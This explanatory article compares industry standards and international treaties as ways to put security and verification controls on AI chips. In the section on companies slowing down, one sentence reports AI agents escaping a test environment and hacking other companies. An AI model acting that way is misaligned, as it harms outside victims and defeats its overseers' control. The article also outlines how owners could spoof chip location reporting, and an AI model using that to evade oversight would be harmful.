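# Industry standards or treaties as ways to put security controls on AI chips

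## AI chip security features and the routes for spreading them

Industry standards and treaties are two ways of putting security controls on AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The best-known AI chips are Google's TPU and NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs). A security control is a feature in or around the chip that reports on, proves or limits how its owner uses it. For example, a control might show which country the chip is in or which software it has loaded. Some of these features are only proposals, while others ship today because cloud customers want to hide their data from other tenants and from the cloud company.

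Governments became interested in AI chip security through export law. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but its officials cannot reliably tell who holds a chip once it has left the country. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, proposes hardware as a remedy. Arms-control researchers are interested in a broader use, which is verifying any agreement between rival states to limit AI development. Each state would need evidence that the others were complying, and the chips might provide it. Both groups want similar features. The dispute is over who could get them built and switched on, and above all whether a voluntary standard could cover the chips that matter most.

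### Why chips are a point of control

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, and only computing power comes as hardware in large buildings. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make computing power easier to govern than the other three inputs.

Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because they need so much power and space. A server with eight H100s, the NVIDIA chip used as an example in much of this literature, draws about 10 kilowatts, so 20,000 H100s need more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A cluster that size requires a power connection, permits and a building that may cover several football fields. Chips are also excludable, because whoever holds one can prevent others from using it. This is not true of a published algorithm, which anyone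 can easily copy and nobody can recall. Chips are countable too, so an inspector can calculate total computing capacity by multiplying the number of chips by their rated operations per second. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the large majority of the most advanced chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

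Concentration among chip designers matters most for spreading a hardware control. When a single designer adds a feature to a product line, every new chip in that line has it, whether or not buyers want it. The feature does little for the installed base (all the AI chips in use at a given time) unless a firmware update can add it to older chips.

Even with these measures, chips are not easy to police. Finding a data centre does not reveal what runs inside it. Chips also reach buyers who are meant to be excluded. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. CNAS describes a case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, put them in a local data centre for inspectors to see, and then sent them on to China. Developers are also learning to train models across scattered sites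 over ordinary internet connections. The largest example in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) has 10 billion parameters, well short of a frontier model, but detecting data centres would lose much of its value if the method caught up.

### The hardware controls, from weakest to strongest

A hardware control does not always require new chips. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) count anything that embeds a policy function in the hardware, including functions that a firmware or driver update can add to a chip's existing features. Ansari rates twenty governance mechanisms from deployable to speculative, and the stronger on-chip mechanisms tend to be less ready to deploy.

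The root of trust is the small part of a chip that must work correctly for every other security check to be reliable. In the H100, it starts from cryptographic keys that NVIDIA fuses into the chip at manufacture. Secure boot uses the root of trust to check the maker's signature on the firmware when the chip powers up, and refuses to run unsigned firmware. This prevents an owner or intruder from loading altered firmware. Chips already ship with both secure boot and a companion feature that blocks a return to older firmware versions with known vulnerabilities.

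Attestation turns this internal check into evidence for somebody else. It is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it is running. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a list of the results that a verifier gets back, and a developer's outline of the process in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* together give the sequence:

1. The verifier, who may be a customer, a cloud company or an inspector, generates a random number and sends it to the chip.
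2. The chip measures its software, which means computing a short digital fingerprint of its firmware and driver code.
3. The chip puts the measurements and the random number into a report, and signs the report with a key that traces back to the one NVIDIA fixed at manufacture.
4. The verifier fetches the chip's certificate and follows the chain of signatures up to NVIDIA's own, checking that no certificate has expired and that NVIDIA has revoked none of them.
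5. The verifier checks the signature on the report and looks for the random number inside. An old report, recorded and replayed, would carry the wrong one.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values for genuine firmware and drivers, which NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* calls "golden" measurements. If they differ, the chip fails.

Passing NVIDIA's attestation check shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip has just responded and that its firmware and driver match what NVIDIA released. None of the results NVIDIA lists concerns the model that the chip is training. The evidence also depends on NVIDIA, which signs and hosts the reference values. Its attestation service collects each GPU's IP address and unique identity. A bank that rents GPUs can probably accept this, but a government that suspects NVIDIA of answering to the US government may not.

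Attestation is also available today. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service that runs attestation checks daily, generally available in May 2026. The service offers attestation on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which came after the H100, but only to owners who install the software.

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine, including whoever administers it. The H100 has one, which prevents a data-centre operator from reading a customer's model. If outsiders cannot interfere with a calculation inside the protected area, the chip could also sign a statement about that calculation, for instance that a training run stayed under a limit, and an inspector would not need to see the model. This second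 use is still being researched. Frontier training runs span hundreds or thousands of chips, and as of April 2026 Ansari did not consider protection across a whole cluster ready for production.

Location verification checks where a chip is, for example by timing its replies to servers at known places. It can show that a chip is not in a forbidden country, but not what the chip is being used for. Much of the technology already exists. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) says NVIDIA has confirmed that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Smugglers have no reason to enrol. *Tracking AI Chips*, published by Georgetown University's CSET in September 2026, concludes that a dedicated system would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and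 would generate leads for investigators, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention.

Compute metering counts the operations a chip performs so that a verifier can check whether its owner has stayed within a limit or reported its use accurately. The H100 already counts its floating-point operations, but NVIDIA built those counters for debugging, and they can be accessed through firmware, so an owner could probably falsify the total. Counters that an inspector could rely on exist only as designs so far. One ambitious design is FlexHEG, a proposal for a guard processor in a sealed enclosure. Ansari cites an estimate that a leading chip firm would need 18 months to four years to develop such a mechanism, and that it would take four more years to spread widely enough.

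With offline licensing, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence, which it uses up as it calculates. In a scheme from the research institute RAND, a GPU whose licence had run out would fall to 1 per cent of its performance. Intel has sold processors with features that a paid licence unlocks, but Ansari classes licensing that AI hardware itself enforces as a matter for research. Offline licensing appeals to a chip's owner because it is predictable, with terms set in advance.

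Remote disablement removes that predictability, because an authority can later decide to switch off chips it has already released, or to withhold the next licence. It too exists only as a design. One proposal would scatter 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each able to stop the logic around it. At about 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The political objection is harder to answer, because whoever controls the switch has power over every country that imports the chips. After Chinese authorities raised questions about NVIDIA's products, the company declared that its chips contain no "kill switches" or backdoors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that checking location by timing requires neither, but this may not reassure a buyer who worries about what controls could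 follow.

All these features were easier to design for a cooperative owner than for a hostile one. CNAS doubts that the existing ones would withstand someone with physical access to the chip, which a smuggler or a treaty-breaking state would have. Ansari proposes making the hardware tamper-evident rather than trying to protect it perfectly, so that physical interference leaves traces an inspector can find. This seems the right standard for a treaty, but it requires someone to inspect the chips.

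### Two routes, and national law between them

The market route spreads hardware controls through voluntary standards, purchasing requirements and insurance or loan terms. A voluntary standard is a published technical specification that firms are not legally required to follow. Several already apply to chips. The Open Compute Project, a consortium that includes almost every large semiconductor and computing firm, runs Caliptra, an open specification for hardware-level protection. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes network chips that attest according to the consortium's guidelines and SPDM, a shared protocol for such exchanges. An accredited laboratory or agency can then certify that a product meets a standard. The established example is the US government's FIPS 140-3, which defines four levels of security for secure processors. Firms have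 a financial reason to comply, because buyers can require certification in a tender, and insurers or banks can make it a condition of cover or credit. The most influential buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, that run the largest cloud data centres.

The treaty route spreads hardware controls through binding agreements between states. Such an agreement needs an obligation, such as reporting every training run above a certain size, a way for each party to verify the others' compliance, and a response to breaches. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), governments could rule out a covert programme if they accounted for nearly all AI chips and confirmed that those chips were doing something else. Inspections and power readings monitor chips from the outside and leave room for error. *Verifying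 International Agreements on AI* (2025) says controls on the chip give a more direct view, but describes their security problems as "severe" and "unsolved".

National law lies between industry standards and treaties. A state can bind the firms under its jurisdiction and attach conditions to exports, and those conditions still apply once the chip is abroad. The current American example is the Chip Security Act. The version a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips carry a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The options it lists include on-site audits and location checks. In November 2026 Congress was still negotiating the text as part of the annual defence bill.

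On any of these routes, making a standard, adopting it and enforcing it are separate steps, often taken by different people. Engineers make a standard by agreeing on a text. A chip firm adopts it by building the feature, but the owner must also turn the feature on. NVIDIA, for example, has built the check in Fleet Intelligence, and each customer decides whether to run it. Enforcement requires that someone checks compliance and that those who fail lose something, such as a contract, an insurance payout or an export licence. Publishing a specification completes only the first step. A statute can also come before the specification, as the Chip Security Act would by imposing the duty first and leaving the Commerce Department to decide the method.

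Ansari expects little from voluntary action. It suits attestation through trusted execution environments and cloud companies' own records, but mechanisms that require hardware changes or coordination between firms are "effectively unavailable" without a legal mandate. This is one researcher's reading of the literature, and it concerns self-regulation, where customers and investors may apply pressure but firms don't have to comply. A hyperscaler that refused to buy uncertified chips would put more pressure on chipmakers, though it is unclear whether any hyperscaler has a reason to refuse.

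People who accept everything up to this point can still disagree about the following:

- Would chip makers build these features, and owners switch them on, without a law? Cloud customers had their own reasons to want attestation. It is harder to name a customer who wants a meter.
- Who would check, and would failing the check cost more than passing it?
- Do the controls hold when the attacker is the chip's owner?
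- Which chips would a standard reach, given that smugglers, rival manufacturers and the existing installed base all have ways of staying outside it?
- Would a state trust evidence from a chip whose root of trust belongs to a company in a rival's territory?
- Would a voluntary standard put the hardware in place for a later treaty, or would it relieve the pressure to negotiate one?

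## The case for industry standards, purchasing rules and insurance

Companies already pay for hardware security when no law makes them. Microsoft designed its own chip to guard cryptographic keys, and Kelly's *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (2025) describes the company putting it into every new Azure cloud server that year. Supporters of the market route argue that if large buyers want protection anyway, the quickest way to spread hardware controls is to agree on a common specification and let those buyers insist on it.

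### Why buyers and chipmakers might cooperate

Companies that buy or rent AI chips have their own reasons to want security controls. An AI developer does not want anyone to copy a model that was expensive to train. A company that rents GPUs wants to hide its data from other tenants. The owner of a large fleet needs an inventory because, as NVIDIA warns its customers, one misconfigured driver or subtle fault can slow work well beyond the machine it is on. Google says it designed Titanium, the security hardware in its data centres, with several kinds of attacker in mind. One is a repair technician who freezes a memory module and takes it out of the building to read its contents. Another is a cloud customer who uses side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing, to work out what somebody else is processing on the same machine. Attestation and trusted execution environments help against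 attackers like these.

Few companies would need to agree. A handful of designers supply most AI chips, and the hyperscalers buy in such quantities that a designer can hardly ignore a demand from two or three of them. After the launch of Caliptra, an open specification for a root of trust, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted that Microsoft and Google would require it in every processor, network chip and storage controller supplied to their data centres. This was a forecast based on conversations with engineers, not an announced rule. Under such a rule, a supplier that left the feature out would lose two of its largest customers. Insurers and lenders could put similar pressure on data-centre owners.

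A standard also needs no government ratification, and the feature stays in the chip when it is exported. An industry body can publish a protocol and its members can start building it into products the same year. But the process can still be slow. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) describes seven years of work on another open-source root of trust, whose first chip has only now reached production.

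Supporters also expect firms to resist features less when they have chosen them. CNAS contrasts Apple's Secure Enclave, a security chip that protects the owner's data and deters theft, with the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip. Apple sells the Secure Enclave as part of its phones and laptops, while Clipper, which had a built-in back door that let officials read private data, is now remembered as a warning. The comparison is a little unfair to regulation, because the problem with Clipper was the back door, and a law could require a security feature without one. Still, a chip designer that has helped to write a specification knows what is in it and can explain that to foreign customers.

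### Caliptra and the Open Compute Project's reviews

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra in 2022, according to the Microsoft blog post *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025). Caliptra is both a specification and a finished design. The CHIPS Alliance (2025), a Linux Foundation project for open hardware, hosts the circuit designs and firmware, which any chipmaker can build into a product free of charge. Chipmakers are meant to use this reference code unchanged. If they do, once an outside researcher finds and fixes a flaw in the shared code, nobody has to find it again in each company's version.

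Caliptra identifies a chip with a method called DICE, which comes from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the Trusted Platform Module. Each chip has a unique secret. As the chip powers up, Caliptra measures each piece of its own firmware before running it, and combines the measurement with the secret to derive the next key. Altered firmware therefore produces different keys, and a chip running it cannot pass for one running the original. The rest of the chip sends Caliptra measurements of the code and settings it uses, which Caliptra stores and signs when a verifier requests them.

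The four founders are competitors or each other's customers, and they could agree on Caliptra partly because its scope is so narrow. Its specification calls the scope "deliberately minimalistic" and gives faster adoption as a reason. The goals cover identity, measurement, firmware updates and recovery from corrupted firmware, but not counting a chip's operations or checking its location. The threat model excludes physical attacks that involve opening the chip, and the specification recommends but does not require defences against less invasive ones, such as inducing errors with a voltage pulse.

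The cost of adding Caliptra is unlikely to deter chipmakers. CHIPS Alliance puts its area at about a quarter of a square millimetre, and an H100 measures roughly 800 square millimetres, so Caliptra would take up about 0.03 per cent of the chip. It also finishes its start-up work in under 200 milliseconds and then sits idle until it is needed.

The founders have kept control of the project. Anyone may contribute code or attend meetings, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that a committee of the four companies settles major technical questions by a three-quarters vote. Three of the four can therefore add a feature, any two can block one, and no government has a vote. The committee also decides who may use the Caliptra trademark. The group put out its first release in 2024 and version 2.1 in October 2025, which is quick for hardware. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to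 Bake Security Into Silicon* noted that Intel stayed out and promoted its own technology.

It is unclear which AI chips on sale contain Caliptra. The specification records commitments to build it into Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and into AMD's server chips, but names no models. Google describes Caliptra as protecting firmware on "CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs" without saying which ones, and Bryankel reports "broad adoption" without naming products. When AMD (2026) launched its MI400 series of AI chips, it advertised secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs but did not mention Caliptra. A launch announcement may omit a component that few customers have heard of. Even so, the founders' commitments to use Caliptra are better documented than its presence in their products, and the specification gives top priority to ordinary server processors and ranks AI accelerators lower.

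A common design does not guarantee that a company has built it well, so Microsoft and Google worked with the Open Compute Project on a review scheme called S.A.F.E. Microsoft's *Fostering AI infrastructure advancements through standardization* explains the commercial motive. Each cloud company had been auditing device firmware separately, and no one else could use the results. Under S.A.F.E., an approved security firm does the audit once and every buyer can read a short report. By late 2023, AMD and the memory maker SK Hynix had published their reports.

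The reviewers work through up to three levels. They look for flaws in a single component, then for flaws in how components interact, and at the highest level they may attack the device physically. In *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025) describe a review in which they disturbed a device's main chip to get past secure boot's firmware checks, and quickly showed that such attacks were plausible. However, the scheme has no pass mark. A manufacturer must publish the short report to claim the endorsement, but the report may list unsolved problems, and a manufacturer that dislikes its results can keep them private. This suits a hyperscaler, which can refuse to buy until it has seen the report, but is much less useful to anyone who is not a customer.

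### Attestation protocols and confidential computing

Parts from different companies need a common format for attestation requests and replies. The *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2019) provides one. DMTF, a non-profit association of technology companies, published the first version in December 2019. Two devices using SPDM first agree on a protocol version and a set of cryptographic algorithms, then follow the usual attestation sequence, from certificates to signed measurements.

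SPDM is good evidence that a standard can cross borders without a treaty. DMTF's members include Huawei and Alibaba as well as NVIDIA, Google and Intel. In February 2026 SPDM became an international standard, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026), after a joint committee of ISO and IEC adopted DMTF's text. The standard supports signatures using SM2, a Chinese national algorithm, as well as algorithms common in Western products. American and Chinese firms can therefore use the same protocol with the cryptography their own governments prefer.

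Companies can agree on a protocol more easily than on whom to trust. NVIDIA's GB200 systems, which connect large numbers of its Blackwell GPUs, use the SPDM protocol in their switch units. According to NVIDIA, four components in each unit, including the network switch chip, report measurements this way, and a Trusted Platform Module covers the software that starts the operating system. But the certificates behind the SPDM reports all lead back to NVIDIA, which does not support anyone else's. Other companies can still take part in the checking. Intel (2026) offers a service that attests NVIDIA's H100 and B200 together with the protected environment on the host processor. The customer then deals with Intel, but the GPU's identity still depends on a key that NVIDIA installed.

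The hardware control with the clearest record of reaching AI chips is NVIDIA's confidential computing, which the company designed itself rather than through a consortium. It is a trusted execution environment on NVIDIA's GPUs, introduced with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Earlier confidential computing products protected only the central processor and its memory. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), NVIDIA extended this protection to the GPU because AI companies were moving more and more of their computation and data there. Microsoft now rents out protected H100s as a standard Azure product. This supports the claim that customers want such features, but it is weaker evidence for common standards, since one dominant designer met the demand with its own product.

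### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service, is the nearest thing to a live trial of the market route. NVIDIA announced it in December 2025, five months before its general release. Customers install a software agent on each server, which sends readings such as power use, temperature and errors to a service that NVIDIA runs. The owner can then see the whole fleet on one dashboard. NVIDIA stresses that customers opt in. The agent can read a machine's state but cannot change it, and its source code is open, so owners can check what it sends. In the same announcement, NVIDIA denied that its GPUs contain tracking hardware. Supporters of the market route can therefore cite Fleet Intelligence as a strong example of a company choosing to offer something close to what it says it would never build in.

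The attestation check does not cover Hopper chips such as the H100, many of which are already in use. For these chips, customers get the dashboard but not the signed evidence. NVIDIA names two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, among the early users but does not say how many chips customers have enrolled.

The location data is weaker than the attestation. The dashboard sorts machines into "compute zones", which are groups the customer has enrolled at the same physical or cloud site. NVIDIA can also see the internet address from which a machine reports. Together these show fairly well where an honest customer's chips are, but a dishonest customer could route the traffic through a relay in another country. The chip signs the measurements of its firmware, but NVIDIA describes no signature on the location, and an owner with the agent's source code could change what the agent reports. A chip that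 stops reporting may have been stolen, or its owner may have uninstalled the agent.

Timing would give firmer evidence. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply takes *t* milliseconds to come back, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and receives the signed answer 8 milliseconds later, the chip must be within 1,200 kilometres. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it look nearer without moving the signing key. CNAS thought in 2024 that NVIDIA's attestation interface for the H100 might already have the core functions for this, and cited an estimate of under $1 million for a software-only version. NVIDIA's descriptions of Fleet Intelligence include no such timing check. The service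 can therefore help an owner find a misplaced server, but it cannot prove to a government that a particular chip has stayed in the country it was sold to.

### Proposals that rely on standards

CNAS wants NIST, the US standards agency, to lead by collecting existing specifications, including Caliptra, S.A.F.E. and NIST's own FIPS 140-3, and working out with industry where they fall short for hardware controls. A chip in a guarded American data centre faces different attackers from one in a smuggler's warehouse, so a specification that suits the first might be inadequate for the second. CNAS does not expect commercial demand alone to spread the standard, and it also proposes that the Commerce Department approve exports more readily when a chip has the right features. This would give designers a reason to build controls that their customers have not asked for.

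Ammann and Dalrymple make the most ambitious claim about demand, in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. They compare the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer. Sellers knew how worn a car was but buyers did not, so buyers held back until the odometer let honest sellers prove the mileage. Similarly, AI developers today cannot prove how they trained a model without giving an auditor access to it. A chip with FlexHEG's guard processor could confirm that a model had passed a safety evaluation without revealing anything else.

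Ammann and Dalrymple nevertheless write that "market participants are unlikely to develop" the technology "on their own", because no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives. They ask for about $30 million over three years, with public backing, to build a working prototype. Industry would then agree on standards and build from open specifications. The sum is tiny next to what AI companies spend on data centres, so if demand were as strong as the odometer comparison suggests, somebody would probably have paid it already. Perhaps each firm would benefit but none could keep enough of the benefit to justify going first, which is the usual reason for public research money.

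Peter Cihon's *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes a broader case for standards in AI development. Cihon argues that international standards can spread safe practices across borders where national rules fall short, and that many of the necessary institutions and rules already exist. Standards bodies such as ISO bring national delegations together, and World Trade Organization rules push member states to base their technical regulations on international standards, so a voluntary standard can shape law in many countries. Cihon cautions that standards will not achieve every goal of AI policy.

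These three proposals argue that standards can get useful features designed, tested and into products early, with governments supplying money or export incentives where commercial demand is not enough. None of them offers standards as a full substitute for agreements between states, and CNAS lists checking compliance with future international agreements among the uses of hardware controls.

### Security for the owner or for the public

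One objection is that security features companies buy for their own benefit may not serve anyone else. A bank that rents GPUs wants proof that the cloud company has not tampered with them. A government may want proof that the bank is not using them to train a dangerous model. The bank will pay only for the first kind of proof, because the second is a check on the bank itself.

Supporters reply that the same attestation can serve both customers and regulators. A regulator could use the signed report that the bank relies on to check that its GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, provided the regulator could send its own random number and get a response. CNAS makes a similar argument about physical security. AI developers want to stop data-centre insiders from extracting their models, and current chips do not protect against someone who can handle the hardware. Making chips resist such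 insiders would also make it harder for an owner to forge a report, since the two threats largely overlap. Developers would pay for the improvement to protect their models, and public authorities would get more reliable evidence.

The reply is convincing for identity, firmware and confidentiality, where the owner and the public want the same facts. It is less convincing for compute metering or a location check by an outside server, which mainly let other people see what the owner is doing. Even when both want the same facts, the owner decides who receives them. A bank can take its business elsewhere if a cloud company refuses to attest, but a regulator with no legal power can't make a similar threat, and the owner gains little by answering it.

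## The case for agreements between states

A cloud company has little reason to answer a regulator's questions, and a government has even less reason to answer a rival's. Supporters of the treaty route think voluntary standards fail here, because the chips that matter most belong to the states and companies competing to build the most capable AI. Their argument goes like this:

1. The gravest risks from AI come from competition between states and between leading developers.
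2. A competitor that fears being overtaken will not hold back alone.
3. A voluntary standard binds only those who are willing to follow it.
4. Restraint therefore needs obligations on all the main competitors, and a way for each to check on the others.

### Competition and the incentive to race

Many people who build AI share the worry about competition. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The letter also said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Competition does not explain every serious risk, though. A small group could use somebody else's model to plan a cyberattack, and a treaty between great powers would reduce that risk only if it also limited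 who can get such models.

The table shows why a state might race even if it would prefer that nobody did. States A and B each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If state A expects state B to hold back, A gets a payoff of 3 by holding back too and 4 by racing. If A expects B to race, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term that *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) applied to the AI companies. A voluntary standard does not change these payoffs, so a state that follows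 it while the other races still gets 1.

An agreement with verification changes the incentives. Suppose B goes back to racing if it catches A cheating, so that A ends up with 2 instead of 4. If the chance of being caught is *p*, cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 4 − 2*p*, on average. Honesty is worth 3, so A does better by complying once *p* is above one half. With these payoffs, verification can miss nearly half of all cheating and still make compliance the better choice.

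But the result depends heavily on the size of the prize. If racing alone were worth 10, because the winner gained a decisive advantage, B would need to catch cheating more than seven times in eight, and early enough to recover. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI would harm even the winner might put the prize at 2.5. Holding back is then A's best choice whenever B does the same, and verification only has to reassure each side that the other is holding back. People may disagree about whether a treaty is feasible because they disagree about the size of the prize.

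Companies sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training. However, a pause after an accident is a much smaller sacrifice than years of restraint.

### A non-proliferation treaty for chips

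In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts members from exporting nuclear material to states that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A new International AI Agency would set safeguards for AI development and check whether states follow them. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that failed the check until it came into compliance.

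Belfield would build the agreement in stages, starting with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique identity and records each transfer. Reports from NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. The next stage would add random audits and a chain of custody, which holds the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip. Members would then require hardware controls in new chips, such as location verification and trusted execution environments, and would withhold chips from non-members only at the end.

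States would join because they want chips. A state cannot easily stockpile them, since each generation is soon out of date. Supply is also more concentrated than in the nuclear trade. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have three manufacturers or fewer, while each controlled dual-use good in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59.

China is the weak point in the case for a treaty, because a treaty is meant to restrain the main competitors, yet Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China. Belfield replies that export controls already shut China out, and that the agreement would at least offer it a way back in. That offer may now appeal less to China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees a "paucity of orders" from China for NVIDIA's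 H200, the best chip China can buy under licence. Bessent attributes this to China trying to build its own chips, although he thinks they are many years behind.

### A "pause button" for large training runs

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more drastic measure, a "Compute Pause Button" meant to stop anyone in the world from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computing power. Each chip would enforce a cap on operations, need a licence to run, and connect at high speed only to an approved set of other chips. A global registry and identity checks on buyers would show who holds the chips, and states would limit exports and production by law.

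The paper compares the system to income tax. A tax code sets the rate, employers withhold the tax before paying workers, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. A cap built into the chip is like withholding, because it acts before the violation is complete. Acting early matters more for AI than for tax, because a government can collect unpaid tax later but may not be able to recover a dangerous model once copies exist.

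The limit is hard to choose. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations for a training run, a figure that regulatory proposals often use, and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster of that size at full speed would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computing, so a fixed limit would soon be too generous. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel revise it regularly, using capability tests to measure how much performance a given amount of computing provides. They do not assume that states have the political will for these measures.

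### FlexHEG and the problem of trusting the chip

A treaty that relies on evidence from chips needs rival states to trust that evidence. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, a report for the British research agency ARIA, address this problem with FlexHEG, in which a guarantee processor shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and monitors the instructions and data going in and out. The processor can count operations, record digital fingerprints of the training data, and sign statements about both. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

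States could use the device in a verification-based agreement, where it produces evidence and governments decide how to respond, or in a ruleset-based agreement, where the chip itself enforces the agreed rules. Those rules would need updating as AI changes, and a single state with the power to update them could shut down everyone else's chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore want a group of approvers to consent to each update, with a supermajority vote as an alternative. Updates would expire after a set time, and a baseline set of rules would remain as a fallback and protect members' rights.

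Proponents of agreements between states doubt that commercial security chips would be good enough. Chipmakers design for less determined attackers and rush products to market, and buyers are poorly equipped to judge the chips' security. One remedy is for rival states to design a device together and make each other justify every design choice. Another is to fit two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. A back door in one would be useless without a matching back door in the other. An international body would also oversee production and keep a registry of chip factories, data centres and older AI chips that lack the device.

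Aarne and Petrie use game theory to examine whether states would enter such an agreement and stay in it, and find that agreements could be stable given reasonable parameters. They acknowledge that their model is simple, with only two actions and two outcomes. Real cheating could be gradual, such as a series of training runs each slightly over the limit, and a two-action model cannot represent that. The finding also depends on which parameters count as reasonable. In the payoff table, the demands on verification rise quickly as the prize grows.

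No one has built a FlexHEG device that meets this standard. According to Ansari, its designers accept that early versions "may need to compromise on security". They also think fully automatic enforcement on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty. An early agreement would therefore probably use the device only to provide evidence.

### Which controls suit which kind of agreement

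Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms also rates how well each would suit four settings, from industry self-regulation to a treaty among many states.

| Setting | Mechanisms that suit it best | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Industry self-regulation | Cloud companies' own records, refusing service to customers, internal limits on training, attestation through trusted execution environments | Records and refusal of service work now; attesting a whole training run needs research |
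| National law | Cloud records, customer identity checks, software that recognises AI training, reporting and licensing rules | Mostly ready or nearly ready |
| Agreement between two states | Location verification, remote attestation, export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment | Mixed |
| Treaty among many states | Compute metering, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches, physical inspection, supply-chain controls | Inspection and some supply-chain controls work now; the rest needs research |

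Self-regulation is the most limited setting in Ansari's analysis, because Ansari almost rules out hardware changes and coordination between firms under it. Caliptra is a partial counterexample, because rival companies agreed on it without any law, but nobody has shown that they would also agree on a control that exposes a chip's owner to outsiders.

Supporters of a treaty also face a problem, because the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. In one of these, proof of training, a developer would save snapshots of a model as it trains, and an inspector would rerun selected stretches to confirm that each snapshot leads to the next. Researchers do not yet have a version that is both provably secure and efficient enough for the largest training runs. Supporters can reply that physical inspection is ready now, so a first agreement could rely on counting chips and visiting data centres.

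These ratings are Ansari's own judgements from published work. Ansari did not survey experts or test the mechanisms. The mapping also leaves out who would support or oppose each mechanism, so it is better evidence about engineering than about what companies or governments would agree to.

### Objections and the arms-control record

Treaties are slow. States founded the IAEA in 1957, but it had no model agreement for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s, and Belfield accepts that similar institutions for AI could take years or decades. Leading AI models change much faster. Belfield suggests starting with steps that are useful without a finished treaty, such as the chip registry. This would shorten the wait for data but not for binding limits, which are the reason for having a treaty.

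States can also leave a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a state that left would lose access to new chips, and its existing ones would gradually fall behind. That might be too slow if the state already had enough chips for one dangerous training run. FlexHEG's time-limited licences would act faster, but a state that worries about its sovereignty may refuse to buy chips that need them.

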